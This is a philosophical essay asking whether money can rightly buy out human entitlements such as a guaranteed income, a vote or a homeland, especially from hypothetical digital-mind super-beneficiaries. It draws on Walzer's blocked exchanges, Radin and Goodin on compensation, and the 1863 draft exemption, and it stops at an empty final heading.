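# Blocked exchanges and the commodification objection to buying out human entitlements

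## The proposal to pay people for what they give up

The commodification objection is the view, in political philosophy, that certain things should not be bought at any price. The usual examples are votes, human organs and citizenship. The objection applies equally to ordinary sales and to buyouts, in which people lose an entitlement and receive payment for it, with or without their consent. An entitlement is a person's or group's claim to a good, a status or a place that others must respect, such as a pension, a seat in a parliament or a village's right to its grazing land. Compensation is payment or goods meant to make up for a loss.

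Few people object to most buyouts. Governments take farmland for railways and pay the farmers, and employers pay workers to retire early. Goodin (2010), in *Theories of compensation*, says compensation has a straightforward moral function, which is to put right what would otherwise count as a wrongful injury to people or their property. If payment does put things right, a rich enough buyer could perhaps acquire anything, including what people rely on to stay alive, to take part in politics or to belong somewhere.

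That worry usually concerns rich and poor humans, but it becomes more extreme with digital minds, meaning possible minds that run on computer hardware and are conscious or otherwise morally significant. Some philosophers think such minds could benefit far more from land, income or political power than humans do. If so, there would be a strong moral case for transferring these things from humans to digital minds. A buyout looks like a decent way to do it, since the humans would be paid for what they lose.

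### Super-beneficiaries

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) introduced the term "super-beneficiary" for "a being that is superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources". The philosopher Robert Nozick had already imagined similar creatures in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). His "utility monsters" gain more from each sacrifice people make for them than those people lose. He meant them as an objection to utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most total well-being. Shulman and Bostrom think engineers might one day build such beings, and three of their reasons matter most here.

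The first is copying. Software can be copied exactly and quickly wherever there is hardware to run it, so a population of digital minds could grow as much in a fraction of a human lifetime as a human population grows over centuries. Their combined claims would be large because there would be so many of them, even if no single copy needed more than a person does.

Digital minds would probably also be cheap to support. They need no food or medicine, and virtual goods tend to cost less than houses and cars. Shulman and Bostrom give a hypothetical example in which the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, providing 120 months of life instead of one.

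The third reason is speed, which, unlike copying, could make a single individual a super-beneficiary. Computer clocks tick millions of times faster than neurons fire. A digital mind with humanlike abilities might therefore think thousands of times faster than a human and experience thousands of subjective years in one calendar year. It could use extra money to buy faster hardware, and so more subjective life, while humans have no comparable way to spend a fortune.

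Shulman and Bostrom list other routes, such as pleasures that don't fade with boredom and preferences that take almost no resources to satisfy. Some of these count only on particular theories of well-being, but nearly every theory includes at least one of them, so Shulman and Bostrom consider the possibility fairly robust.

They also argue that people who reject utilitarianism do not escape the problem. If a state pays everyone an equal basic income and digital minds qualify, the stipend falls as they multiply until a human can no longer live on it. If every adult mind has one vote, digital minds soon become an overwhelming majority and control taxation and property law. A simple utilitarian would hand over everything to digital minds and let humanity perish once it was no longer useful. Many other moral theories forbid taking people's possessions in this way, however much good it would do.

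Paying humans for what they give up seems to offer a compromise between these positions. Shulman and Bostrom favour dividing resources between the two populations and do not propose such payments. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman 2023) does discuss compensation, but from humans to AI systems that have borne restrictions for the sake of public safety. Still, the idea that those who gain should pay those who lose is so familiar from law and economics that anyone who takes super-beneficiaries seriously will soon encounter it.

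### Three offers and an argument

Suppose a super-beneficiary, or an institution acting for many digital minds, makes three offers, each of $10 million per person.

- **A guaranteed income.** A state guarantees every adult $20,000 a year for life. The buyer offers an adult $10 million, or 500 years' worth of the guarantee, to give it up permanently.
- **A vote.** A citizen gives up the right to vote in all future elections and keeps every other right.
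- **A homeland.** The 10,000 inhabitants of an island leave it for good, with permission to settle elsewhere. The total comes to $100 billion.

The argument for allowing such transfers has three premises:

1. The claimant gains more from the entitlement than the holder loses by giving it up.
2. The claimant can pay the holder enough to leave the holder no worse off.
3. Someone whom a transfer leaves no worse off has no remaining complaint about it.

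Therefore the transfer is permissible.

The first two premises rest on simple arithmetic. Let *w* be the smallest payment that would leave the holder no worse off, and *v* the largest payment the claimant could make without ending up worse off. If *v* is greater than *w*, any price between them benefits both sides. For example, if an islander's *w* is $2 million and the buyer's *v* is $50 million, a price of $10 million leaves the islander $8 million better off and the buyer $40 million better off.

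A being that produces well-being efficiently does not necessarily have a high *v*. A super-beneficiary that spends $10 million on an entitlement gives up all the well-being it could have produced with that money, so it has a reason to buy only if the entitlement does something for it that the same money spent elsewhere would not. For example, an island might have cheap power and plenty of cooling water, or a block of votes might decide who owns the hardware on which digital minds run. Buying out an income guarantee would free a treasury from a commitment with no end date. A newly copied digital mind with no savings, on the other hand, might gain enormously from a piece of land but be unable to pay anything for it, so someone else would have to fund the buyout.

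A digital buyer would also need the legal power to own money and make binding contracts. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) includes a case for giving digital people both, and Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, treat these basic private-law rights as the foundation for any further law of advanced AI. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, reply that almost any rights for AI would start a slide towards human disempowerment. Even if their argument succeeds and digital people are denied these rights, a company or a human billionaire could make the same offers.

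### How far the first premise is a guess

Digital super-beneficiaries are a hypothesis about future systems, not current ones. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, calls digital minds of any sort "largely hypothetical" for now. His forecast of hundreds of millions by the early 2030s counts systems with observable traits such as stable goals and a coherent personality, and leaves open whether they feel anything. Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026), in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, combined 13 perspectives on consciousness and found that the evidence weighs against consciousness in 2024 language models, though not decisively. According to the survey *The state of AI consciousness research*, Butlin, Long and colleagues concluded in 2026 that no current system is a strong candidate for consciousness, but that building a system with many of the relevant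 features looks feasible with existing techniques.

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, flatly denies that AIs are conscious. In *A warning about 'model welfare'*, Suleyman (2026) criticises Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, for telling Claude that its moral status is uncertain.

Even a conscious machine need not be a super-beneficiary. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, asked 67 people with relevant expertise what share of all digital-mind welfare, ten years after the first digital mind, would belong to individuals with more than 1,000 times a human's capacity for welfare. The median answer was 7.5% and the most common was zero. Sceptical respondents doubted that anyone would have a commercial reason to build such a being, or that welfare grows in step with computing power. Some thought the comparison with humans had no clear meaning. The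 sample probably over-represents people who take digital minds seriously, which gives the low figure more weight. But the question did not cover the combined claims of a vast population of ordinary digital minds, which copying alone could produce.

### Which premises the objection denies

Someone who raises the commodification objection can grant all of this, including the first premise, and accept the whole argument as it applies to most property. If a digital mind wants a warehouse and pays the owner well for it, the owner has no grounds for complaint. The objector rejects the second or third premise only for certain entitlements.

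The homeland is the clearest case against the second premise. For Nozick, a payment fully compensates a person if it leaves them no worse off than they would otherwise have been, so that they are indifferent between keeping the thing and losing it with payment. In *The Irreplaceability of Place*, Madock writes about small island states whose people may lose their land, and argues that no payment can meet this standard for a homeland, because its value is historical, personal and sacred. Madock uses Goodin's distinction between compensation that gives people new means to the ends they already had and compensation that helps them take up different ends. An islander with $10 million can live very comfortably abroad, but Madock thinks the money neither replaces the island nor makes a different life an adequate substitute, and that offering a substitute may even add to the harm.

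An obvious reply is that some islanders might take the money gladly, and by Nozick's test they are fully compensated. The objector then has to say either that those islanders misjudge their loss or that a person's own indifference is the wrong measure of it. The second answer seems more promising to me than it may first appear, but it has the drawback of overruling people about their own lives.

 

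The example of the vote challenges the third premise instead. One ballot almost never decides an election, so a citizen who sells theirs for $10 million is better off by any ordinary measure. If the sale is still wrong, it must be for some reason other than the seller's loss. Similar puzzles arise in law. Kamm, in *Baselines and Compensation*, examines wrongful acts that leave the victim no worse off, because the same injury would have happened anyway, or even better off. A careless driver who breaks a man's leg, and so keeps him off a ferry that sinks, has still wronged him. Other people may also have a complaint about a sold vote, such as the citizens who now face a buyer holding thousands of votes. The third premise covers only the holder, so the argument also needs to assume that nobody else has a complaint.

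The guaranteed income is the hardest of the three cases for the objector, because the buyer offers money for money, and a great deal more of it. But the holder of a guaranteed income cannot gamble it away or lose it to fraud. A person who sells it at 30 may be far richer that day and destitute at 70, with no claim left on anyone. This shows that the payment failed to make up for the loss if the exchange is judged over a whole life, but if it is judged on the day of the sale, it shows that a person can have a complaint despite full payment.

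### Low prices and broken promises

Critics often raise two other complaints about buyouts alongside the commodification objection, and both are easier to answer. One is that the price is too low. Shulman and Bostrom expect digital minds to make possible an economy many orders of magnitude larger than today's, in which $10 million for an island could seem grossly unfair within a few years. But a critic who makes this complaint accepts that some price would be fair, so a larger payment or a share in the buyer's future income would answer it.

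The other danger is that the payer will not pay. Goodin notes that the New Welfare Economists, a twentieth-century school, relied on the possibility that those who gain from a policy could compensate those who lose. The argument for buyouts requires actual payment, because its third premise is about people whom the transfer leaves no worse off, and losers who are never paid remain worse off. With digital minds, the danger of default could be severe. Bostrom and Shulman point out that if wars and expropriations kept their historical frequency but happened at digital speed, a human would have to survive an implausible number of them to live a normal lifespan. Their suggested remedies include "treaty bots", AI systems built to enforce an agreement permanently. Payment in advance is a simpler safeguard, but the islanders would still depend on the law to protect the money in their bank accounts.

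Changing the terms of the offer therefore shows which complaint a critic is making. If the price were ten times higher and the money were safely in the islanders' hands before anyone boarded a boat, a critic who was worried about the price or the payer should drop the complaint. A critic who still says that the island was not for sale is making the commodification objection.

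## What may be blocked: giving away, selling, or being paid after a taking

A critic who says that an island is not for sale may mean that the islanders should never hand it over, even as a gift, that they may give it away but should not take money for it, or that they may take money as long as nobody auctions it to the highest bidder. Each complaint calls for a different rule. None of them obviously applies when a government takes the island without asking and pays the islanders afterwards, because the islanders have neither given it away nor sold it.

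### Gifts, sales and markets

The political philosopher Shai Agmon (2024), in *The moral limits of what, exactly?*, argues that writers on the limits of markets often confuse four things:

- alienation, which is the transfer of a good from one person to another, with or without payment
- commodification, which is buying and selling the good, for money or by barter
- marketization, which is trading it in a market system, where supply and demand set the price
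- privatization, which is moving something from public into private hands

We can distinguish objections to alienation from objections to commodification by asking whether a free gift would also be objectionable. Many people who oppose selling kidneys admire someone who donates one to a stranger, so they object to commodification. They would think swapping a kidney for a flat no better than selling it for cash. Citizens, however, may not give their ballots to a friend even for free, so the rule against transferring votes is a rule against alienation, though money may make the offence worse.

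Agmon separates commodification from marketization by imagining a government that buys kidneys at a fixed price and allocates them to patients by need, also at a fixed price. People still sell their kidneys, but nobody bids for them. This scheme should satisfy a critic who feared that rich patients would outbid poor ones, but it will not satisfy one who thinks nobody should pay for a body part.

The gift test needs some care because a ban on gifts does not prove that payment is also wrong. States pay judges, yet a judge may not pick a litigant and hear the case as a favour, even for free. Soldiers also draw salaries but cannot choose whom to defend. The trouble in these jobs would come from people choosing whom they serve, and the salary does no harm.

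A total ban on sales may also rest on a worry about the market that individual sales could create. Agmon describes a social worker, Hanna, who sees nothing wrong in principle with paying for an adoption but objects to a market that puts prices on babies. If no regulation could keep single sales from growing into a market, she would support banning them all. A state could forbid people to sell their guaranteed incomes for the same kind of reason, while granting that a single sale by a well-advised adult would do no harm.

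The gift test gives mixed results for the three offers in the previous section. Nobody would stop an heiress from declining her guaranteed income, so an objection to selling it must concern the money or the fact that she can never reclaim it. Islanders may also leave home without payment, one family at a time, though it is less clear that they may together give the island to another people. The result for the vote depends largely on what the buyer gets. A citizen may not give a ballot away but may stay at home on election day for no reason. If the buyer only pays people to stay at home, the objection must be to the payment or to a promise that covers every future election.

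Agmon deliberately leaves open whether any of these objections is right. His categories help most when a critic's words fit more than one. The political theorist Michael Walzer objects to letting men buy exemption from a wartime draft, as the United States did in 1863. If he means that nobody can pass on the duty to serve, a man may not take his brother's place even out of love. If he means that private individuals should not decide who serves, he is objecting to privatization, and a law that let the army approve unpaid substitutes might satisfy him.

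### What the law can forbid

Lawyers had drawn some of these lines earlier, when asking how someone can get an entitlement that the law has given to someone else. *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) describes three kinds of rule. Under a property rule, a buyer needs the holder's consent and must pay a price the holder accepts. Under a liability rule, someone may take or destroy the entitlement by paying a value set by a court or another public body, even if the holder would have demanded more. An inalienability rule forbids a transfer even between a willing buyer and a willing seller.

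A single house can fall under all three. Its owner may sell it to a neighbour at any price they agree on. The government may take it for a road and pay what a court thinks it is worth. And if the owner is drunk when he signs the contract, the sale is void. So "inalienable" describes what a holder may do in certain circumstances, and the same thing may be open to sale or seizure in others.

Calabresi and Melamed also point out that a state may forbid the sale of an entitlement and still set the compensation due to someone who loses it. Courts have long awarded damages for the loss of an arm, for example, while the law has forbidden its sale.

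They explain such bans by saying that a society sometimes wants everyone to have a minimum of certain goods, such as education or bodily integrity, whatever individuals prefer. Otherwise, they argue, it could just hand out money. A guaranteed income is already money, so a state that forbids people to sell it must think that a steady income for life is worth more to them than a lump sum they would rather have.

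In *Market-Inalienability*, the legal scholar Margaret Jane Radin (1987) calls a thing market-inalienable if people may give it away but not sell it. This category lies between free sale and full inalienability. A state might ban sales partly to encourage gifts, as many do with organs and some with blood. In Agmon's terms this is a rule against commodification, although he objects that Radin's name for it does not distinguish a single sale from a whole market. Radin later wrote that few things can be sold but not given away, and Agmon replies with his examples of judges and soldiers.

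Judith Andre published a taxonomy of blocked exchanges in 1992. According to Agmon, it classifies goods, while his own classifies what people do with them. Andre distinguishes goods that nobody should be able to alienate from goods that nobody should exchange for gain, and she considers whether barter is less troubling than payment in money. Agmon objects that "exchange for gain" covers both a private bargain and an organised market.

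The word "gain" is still useful for discussing buyouts. Many countries that ban the sale of kidneys let a donor recover travel costs and lost wages, because a donor who only breaks even has not profited from the kidney. Likewise, an islander who loses $2 million and is paid exactly $2 million gains nothing. A critic who objects only to profiting from a homeland would have to accept that payment and reject the $10 million, which is a strange result if the aim was to protect the islanders.

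### Giving something up once and giving it up for good

The legal theorist Randy Barnett defines a right as inalienable if its holder's consent is not enough to extinguish or transfer it. People can still waive many rights on a particular occasion even though they cannot give them up permanently. A patient who lets one surgeon operate keeps the right to refuse the next surgeon, and a citizen who skips an election can vote in the following one.

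All three $10 million offers are for permanent buyouts. A buyer who rented the island for a season, or paid a citizen for one year of the guaranteed income, would be asking for much less, and the holder could refuse next time. Some of the unease about buyouts might disappear if they were temporary, but not all of it, since selling a vote in a single election is a crime in most democracies.

The hardest case of permanent surrender is voluntary slavery. In *Toward a Libertarian Theory of Inalienability*, the libertarian economist Walter Block (2003) imagines a poor father whose child has a deadly illness that costs $1 million to cure. A rich man will pay if the father becomes his slave, to command and even to kill as he likes, and the father is eager to accept. But the law will not enforce the contract, so the father could walk away at any time. The rich man therefore doesn't pay, and the child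 dies. The rule that protects the father's freedom prevents him from trading it for his child's life, which he values far more.

Block concludes that people should be able to sell anything they own, including themselves, and that an owner who may not sell something does not fully own it. He knows of only one other libertarian who has defended this position, Robert Nozick in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*.

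John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people should not be free to sell themselves into slavery. The reason for letting people run their own lives, he wrote, is respect for their liberty. A man who sells himself gives up all his later liberty, so the sale defeats the purpose that justified leaving the choice to him. Mill thought this reasoning applied much more widely, and he doubted that any agreements, except those about money, should leave people no freedom to withdraw.

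The father could reply that he is using his liberty for what he cares about most. A defender of Mill then has to say that one choice, however well motivated, cannot settle what others may do to a man for the next forty years. That seems right about the power to whip and kill him. It is less obviously right about a contract that binds him to work for ten years and leaves him his other rights, and the father might well want the law to enforce such a contract.

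Murray Rothbard, a libertarian whom Block otherwise admires, thought that enforceable voluntary slavery was impossible. He argued that a man can sell today's labour but cannot part with his own will. As long as the man obeys willingly he is not a slave, and once he changes his mind and the master uses force, the slavery is no longer voluntary. Block answers that the dispute is about force against the man's body, so his will is irrelevant. Convicts keep their wills, he says, and states lock them up anyway. This reply shows that an unwilling person can be held, but not that a contract can justify holding him, because states imprison convicts for what they have done to others and not because they agreed to it.

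Block also considers a puzzle that goes back to Rousseau, which is that the master's first order could be to hand back the $1 million. Block suggests giving the money to the doctor at once, or adding a clause that forbids the order. But a man who can enforce that clause in court still has a legal claim against his master, and Block accepts that the result is not quite full slavery. Anyone who sells the means of protecting what they receive has the same problem. The seller of a vote keeps every other right, including the right to the $10 million, but the value of that money depends on tax and property laws that other people will now write. Mill's argument does not rule out such a sale, but selling a vote is closer to his case than selling a guaranteed income is.

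### From "not for sale" to "not to be taken"

The sellers discussed so far have been willing, but a buyout may go ahead without the holder's consent. The objection may then seem stronger, since if consent and payment together cannot make a transfer acceptable, payment alone surely cannot. A law that stopped an islander from selling her land but let a stranger seize it and pay her for it would look absurd.

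Jury service is a counterexample because a public body may demand it even though nobody may buy it. Courts summon citizens to serve, pay them a small fee and can punish those who refuse. If a litigant paid a citizen to sit on the same jury, both of them could go to prison. Quarantine is similar. Few people think a person's freedom of movement should be for sale, but health officers may confine someone with smallpox. Goodin notes in *Utilitarianism as a public philosophy* that nobody makes this authority depend on repaying lost wages.

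The converse fails too. A baker may sell a year's labour to a bakery, but the bakery may not seize the baker and pay for the year afterwards. Whether others may take something and whether its holder may sell it are separate matters, and all four combinations occur:

| | A public body may take it and pay | Nobody may take it, even with payment |
|---|---|---|
| **The holder may sell it** | Farmland in the path of a railway | A wedding ring |
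| **The holder may not sell it** | A juror's service | A vote |

The argument fails because there can be reasons for a taking that do not apply to a sale. Courts need juries, and they choose jurors by lot from rich and poor alike. If litigants could buy jurors, money would decide who served on the jury. Fairness is therefore the reason both to compel jury service and to ban its sale.

How far a ban on sales extends to takings depends on the reason for the ban. If the concern is what a buyer could do, as with juries, the ban may not extend to a public body that takes the same thing for a proper purpose. A concern about the holder's loss probably applies to both sales and takings. Radin calls property personal when it is so bound up with someone's identity that taking it and replacing it with money would harm that person. A family home may be personal in this sense, while a landlord's spare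 flat is fungible, meaning that the landlord could exchange it for its market value and be no worse off. A forced sale of personal property does at least as much damage as a voluntary one.

A modest part of the tempting argument holds. If consent and payment together do not justify a transfer, payment alone does not either, so a paid taking needs some other justification, such as a public need or a fair way of sharing a burden. The juror's fee, for example, does not help justify the summons. Objectors also need a further argument, because a government might have good reason to take an island that its inhabitants may not sell.

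The need for a separate argument is greater with a super-beneficiary. *Rethinking Legal Rights* (1986) explains that under a liability rule, people who value an entitlement more than its holder can take it without negotiating and pay damages. Lawyers usually recommend such rules where bargaining would be too slow or too expensive. But a super-beneficiary would, by hypothesis, gain more from a great many entitlements than the humans who hold them. If it could also pay the damages, a general liability rule would let it take almost anything it wanted at a price set by someone other than the holder.

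### Payment as an equivalent and payment as redress

Compensation might imply that money can replace what a person lost, even when nobody has sold anything. Radin (1993), in *Compensation and Commensurability*, asks what it means when a court awards $100,000 to someone who has lost an arm. One answer, which Radin calls the commodified conception of compensation, is that the arm was worth $100,000 and the injurer has in effect bought it. On this view, a victim who receives the right sum is indifferent between the arm and the money.

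On the other understanding, the payment is redress. It shows the victim that her rights matter and makes the wrongdoer acknowledge the wrong by giving up something important. Money suits this purpose because people care about it, and it may be the only important thing a company can give up. The payment can serve as redress even though no sum is equal to the arm.

Radin finds both ideas in American law. The Second Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of injury law, says that "a sum of money is not the equivalent of peace of mind", yet the same passage describes damages as a return for suffering that corresponds very roughly to its extent. The two conceptions have different consequences when a victim dies or falls into a permanent coma. If damages replace something she owned, her heirs can inherit the claim like her other property, but if damages are meant to console her, it is hard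 to see what the money could do for her now. Courts traditionally awarded damages for suffering only if the victim was conscious of it, which Radin takes as a possible sign that they did not regard freedom from pain as property.

The third premise of the argument for buyouts is that someone left no worse off has no remaining complaint. Only payment as an equivalent could support that premise. Redress is due because the victim has a complaint, so a promise of redress cannot prove that the victim will have no complaint. An injurer who pays in full has done what he now owes, but he still should not have caused the injury.

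Radin's account fits a lawful taking less well, because a government that takes a farm for a railway may have done nothing wrong that calls for redress. She mentions a third kind of payment, typical of social insurance, which gives people what they need to live decently and is neither a purchase price nor an acknowledgement of fault. Help with resettling would be a payment of this kind, and it could be generous without implying that anyone had bought the islanders' home.

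### New means or different ends

Goodin instead grants that money can leave people as well off as they were, and asks in what way they are as well off. He calls talking books for a blind person means-replacing compensation, because they let the person go on reading. He calls a Mediterranean cruise for someone whose husband has died ends-displacing compensation, because it offers pleasures of another sort. Madock borrowed this distinction from Goodin.

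Public policy mostly compensates people by replacing the means they have lost. Goodin cites an Oxford survey of 18 kinds of financial support for ill and injured people in Britain. Only four or five paid anything for suffering or lost faculties, and the rest covered lost income or extra expenses. He adds that monogamous societies do not let a blind man take two wives, even if a second marriage would make him happier overall. People would think that offering him a second wife had nothing to do with his blindness.

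This is puzzling to a welfare economist. If someone is indifferent between two bundles of goods, providing the cheaper one is the better policy. Goodin replies that this view overlooks a redistribution within a single life. A government that pays people to replace their old projects with new ones has decided for them what their lives will be about. People generally want their lives to be coherent and want to choose their own projects. Goodin imagines someone selling his house without his consent, at a price he would gladly have accepted if he could have been reached. He would be no poorer, but he would still have a complaint because nobody asked him.

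The example is a good objection to the third premise. It also shows a limit of Goodin's argument, which applies only to forced exchanges. He does not object when painters freely sell irreplaceable canvases. He would therefore protect some things from forced exchange even though their owners may sell them, and he gives no reason to stop a willing islander from taking the $10 million.

Under this distinction, paying $10 million for the guaranteed income would be close to pure replacement of means, because the money would buy everything the income had bought and an annuity could restore most of the security. The island is the opposite case, for the reasons Madock gave. The vote could fit either category, depending on why a person values it. Someone who cares only about influencing policy might achieve more with $10 million in campaign donations than with a lifetime of ballots, but the donations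 would not help someone who values being counted as an equal.

People's reluctance to insure certain things may be evidence that they see the difference. Goodin quotes a vicar whose church lost a Constable painting worth £100,000 but had insured it for only £2,000, because it never meant to sell the painting and could never replace it. Radin notes that hardly anyone insures against pain and suffering, and suggests that people may refuse to regard their own pain as something money could replace. Economists offer the simpler explanation that money is less useful after certain losses because it cannot buy back what has gone. The vicar's remark fits both explanations, so we cannot tell which is right from the fact that people don't insure these things.

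When a British commission on a third London airport asked residents what price would compensate them for moving, 8% said that no price would. Goodin thinks the government might still be right to build the airport, all things considered, but it could not tell those residents that they had no grounds for complaint because it would pay them.

### When promised redress becomes a price

Most people think it decent to pay £100,000 to the widow of a soldier killed by a sniper. Goodin observes that using that figure beforehand to decide whether to buy soldiers flak jackets would be quite different. In his second example, street lighting would cost £3,000 and prevent two rapes. If the council planned to pay each victim £1,000 instead, it would save £1,000, but doing so would be monstrous. The victims should receive compensation if the attacks happen, but the council may not count that compensation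 as the cost of letting them happen.

Redress can be promised before the harm without becoming a price. Armies set widows' pensions before wars begin, and this does not put a price on soldiers as long as no general weighs the pensions against the cost of protective jackets. Redress becomes a price when someone compares it with the cost of avoiding the harm, or with the profit from causing it, and goes ahead because the payment is smaller. Railway companies do this with farmland every day, often harmlessly. For lives and homelands, it is what the objector feared from a sale, except that the holder cannot refuse.

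A promise can also turn into a price gradually. Reformers in the United States proposed fixing awards for pain and suffering by schedule, and one group favoured a nine-point scale that insurers used for malpractice claims, running from fright without physical injury up to death. A schedule makes awards more consistent, but anyone planning to cause harm can also use it to work out what they will have to pay. The legal scholar Richard Abel wanted to abolish damages for pain because he thought they turned experience into a commodity. Radin is less sure. She suspects courts still largely treat such payments as redress, while academic writers increasingly treat them as equivalent to the harm. She admits she doesn't know how to find out whether such payments weaken people's sense that some things have no price.

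The buyout argument fails this test. The buyer takes the island because it is worth far more to the buyer than the payment, so the payment is a price, whatever it is called. A government with an independent reason to take the island could keep its payment from being a price by having one body decide whether the reason was good enough and another set the payment afterwards. The islanders could still be paid before they left, as long as nobody had used the amount to decide that they should go.

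## Walzer's blocked exchanges

Michael Walzer's *Spheres of Justice* (1983) contains the best-known explanation of why money should be unable to buy certain things, which the distinction between gifts, sales and takings does not explain. In the fourth chapter, *Money and Commodities*, Walzer asks what money can buy before he asks how it should be distributed. If a billionaire can buy only yachts, his fortune matters little to people who don't want one, but they have reason to worry if he can also buy judges.

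### From what goods mean to who should have them

Walzer starts from the claim that people create goods together and give them their meaning. Bread can be food, the body of Christ or a way to welcome a guest, depending on the society. He argues that once we know what a good means to the people who share it, we know how they should distribute it. Reiner (2025) gives some of Walzer's examples in *Walzer and Justice*: medical care should go to the sick, and love is a good reason to marry someone but a bad reason to give them a government job.

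Walzer argues that each kind of good has its own "sphere", with its own rule about who should get what. He calls a good dominant if the people who hold it can use it to get other kinds of goods, regardless of what those goods mean. Noble birth was dominant in some societies, and money tends to be dominant in capitalist ones. His remedy is for society to block certain exchanges so that money buys only what belongs in the market.

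Walzer does not want to abolish markets. In his view, a shopkeeper who tempts people with things they don't need is harmless as long as he isn't selling votes or cornering the wheat supply in a drought. *Spheres of Justice #6* (2019), a summary of the chapter, quotes his remark that the market is "a zone of the city, not the whole of the city".

Walzer calls the result complex equality and contrasts it with simple equality, in which everything is for sale and everyone has the same amount of money. Simple equality would not last. Arneson (1990), in *Against "Complex Equality"*, imagines a man who spends all his cash on candyfloss, leaving him poorer and the seller richer. A state could keep equalizing everyone's money, but Walzer thinks it would need so much power that people would compete to control it. He would let some people have far more of a particular good than others, as long as it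 does not bring them everything else.

Arneson replies that complex equality need not be very equal. The same people could come out on top in every sphere, by a wide margin and for the right reason each time. Walzer answered that such a society would be unequal, but that this outcome would also strongly suggest that a society of equals had never been a real possibility. Arneson takes this answer as a concession, because it appeals to the ordinary kind of equality that Walzer claimed to have replaced. Reiner defends what Walzer called a "democratic wager", that talents as different as physical strength, memory and compassion do not all belong to the same people.

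Walzer's assumption that different people will come out ahead in different spheres is reasonable for humans, although success at school, high income and good health do tend to go together. It would probably fail for digital minds, because engineers could perhaps give one mind the best available abilities of every kind and then copy it a million times. Such minds could win public offices on talent, and super-beneficiaries might have the strongest claim to goods distributed by need. None of this would involve a blocked exchange. Walzer's theory gives humans a reason to refuse a buyout, but much less protection against a claimant who deserves or needs the same things more.

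### Fourteen things that money may not buy

Walzer lists fourteen blocked exchanges, drawn mainly from the United States of his time. He does not group them, but they seem to rest on about six different reasons:

| Reason for the block | What money may not buy |
|---|---|
| The buyer would gain power over other people | Human beings; political power and influence; criminal justice; political offices |
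| Every citizen should have it without paying | Freedom of speech, press, religion and assembly; rights to marry and have children; the right to leave the country; basic welfare services, such as police protection and schooling |
| Citizens owe it to one another | Exemption from military service, jury duty and other work that the community imposes |
| The seller has no decent alternative | Desperate exchanges |
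| Buying it defeats the purpose | Prizes and honours; divine grace; love and friendship |
| The sale is a crime | Murder, blackmail, some drugs and other criminal sales |

Walzer's examples of love and prizes do little to support an objection to buyouts. A man who pays people to like him does not gain friends, so the law has little need to stop him. But a buyer that wants an island for its cheap power and cooling water does get them by buying the island.

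The ban on selling human beings covers people who would sell themselves, such as the father in Block's example. They may still sell their labour and the things they make. Walzer adds that the ban protects personal liberty only against sale, since a state may still conscript or imprison its citizens.

Political power needs special protection because governments use it to maintain all the other boundaries. A buyer who acquired enough of it could repeal the remaining blocks. This is a reason to forbid every sale of a vote or official decision, however little difference it makes.

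Under Walzer's rule about basic welfare, everyone gets a minimum of policing and schooling without paying, but shopkeepers may hire extra guards and parents may hire tutors. He would restrict these purchases only if they damaged what the community provides for everyone. An ordinary family that hires a tutor does no such damage, but a buyer rich enough to hire every good teacher on an island would leave the other children with a much worse school. The same kind of purchase can therefore become objectionable when the buyer has more money.

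The rule does not settle whether someone may sell the minimum itself, such as a guaranteed income. Walzer's ban on desperate exchanges, or trades of last resort, might settle it. His examples are minimum wages, the eight-hour day and safety regulations, which stop workers from competing for jobs by accepting ever worse conditions. He sees these laws as a milder version of the ban on slavery, and admits that people will always argue about what counts as desperate. The philosopher Debra Satz provides a useful test when she worries about offers that "no one with a decent alternative would ever accept" (quoted in *Troy Jollimore on Markets and Morality*).

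By that test, a starving man who sells his income guarantee for $500 has made a desperate exchange, but a comfortable teacher who sells hers for $10 million has not. A ban may harm even the starving man. Cato Unbound's *Are Rossman’s Obfuscation Mechanisms Cynical, or the Best Available Compromise?* (2016) warns that such a trade may be a desperate person's only way out of their situation.

Walzer's list of fourteen blocked exchanges does not include the sale of a homeland. He could easily add it by his own method, because the islanders might regard their island as the place where they belong and not as real estate. But the block would then depend on their view of the island, and they may disagree with one another.

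### The $300 exemption

Walzer's main example of a boundary that citizens fought over comes from the American Civil War. The Union's first draft law, in 1862, let a drafted man hire someone to serve in his place, and some draftees advertised for substitutes, offering up to $1,500. In March 1863 Congress passed the Enrollment Act, which kept substitution and also let draftees avoid service by paying the government $300. The act covered able-bodied men aged 20 to 45, according to the Bill of Rights Institute's *The Draft and the Draft Riots of 1863*, and officials drafted men only where a district had too few volunteers.

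The $300 fee helped some men who could not have afforded a substitute. It also held down the price of substitutes, since a draftee had little reason to pay one much more than he could pay the government. But the fee was still about a year's wages for a labourer. *Draft Evasion in the North during the Civil War, 1863-1865* (Levine, 1981) quotes a parody of a popular song in which the recruits say they "hadn't no 300 dollars" and no rich parents.

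The first draft took place in July 1863 and set off four days of riots in New York. The introduction to The New York Times' *A New York Rioter Explains His Opposition to the Draft*, a letter from a participant, lists African Americans, draft officials, wealthy businessmen and Protestant missionaries among the victims.

Walzer concludes that a state cannot impose a dangerous duty on its citizens and then excuse those who pay. Letting people pay turned the defence of the republic into a private transaction. He thinks people could have made this objection even against the majority, since the majority might have misunderstood its own institutions. But in this case, he says, the resentment of masses of citizens set the limit on what could be sold.

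The substitutes may have had no complaint. For a labourer, $1,500 was about five years' pay, and many would have thought it worth the risk. The draft also forced few men to fight. Levine reports that the four drafts called 776,829 men, but the army held only 46,347 of them, about 6%, to service. If the exemption was still wrong, the people with a complaint were those who could neither pay nor refuse. The third premise of the argument for buyouts leaves them out.

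The episode is less convincing, though, as evidence of a shared meaning. Congress had passed the law, and thousands of men used it without apparent shame. Some of those who rioted against it also attacked their Black neighbours, so they can hardly have been defending an idea of equal citizenship that everyone shared. Walzer may be right about what American citizenship required in 1863, but he seems to have reached that conclusion by choosing the best of several ideas Americans held.

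### When the buyer grows richer

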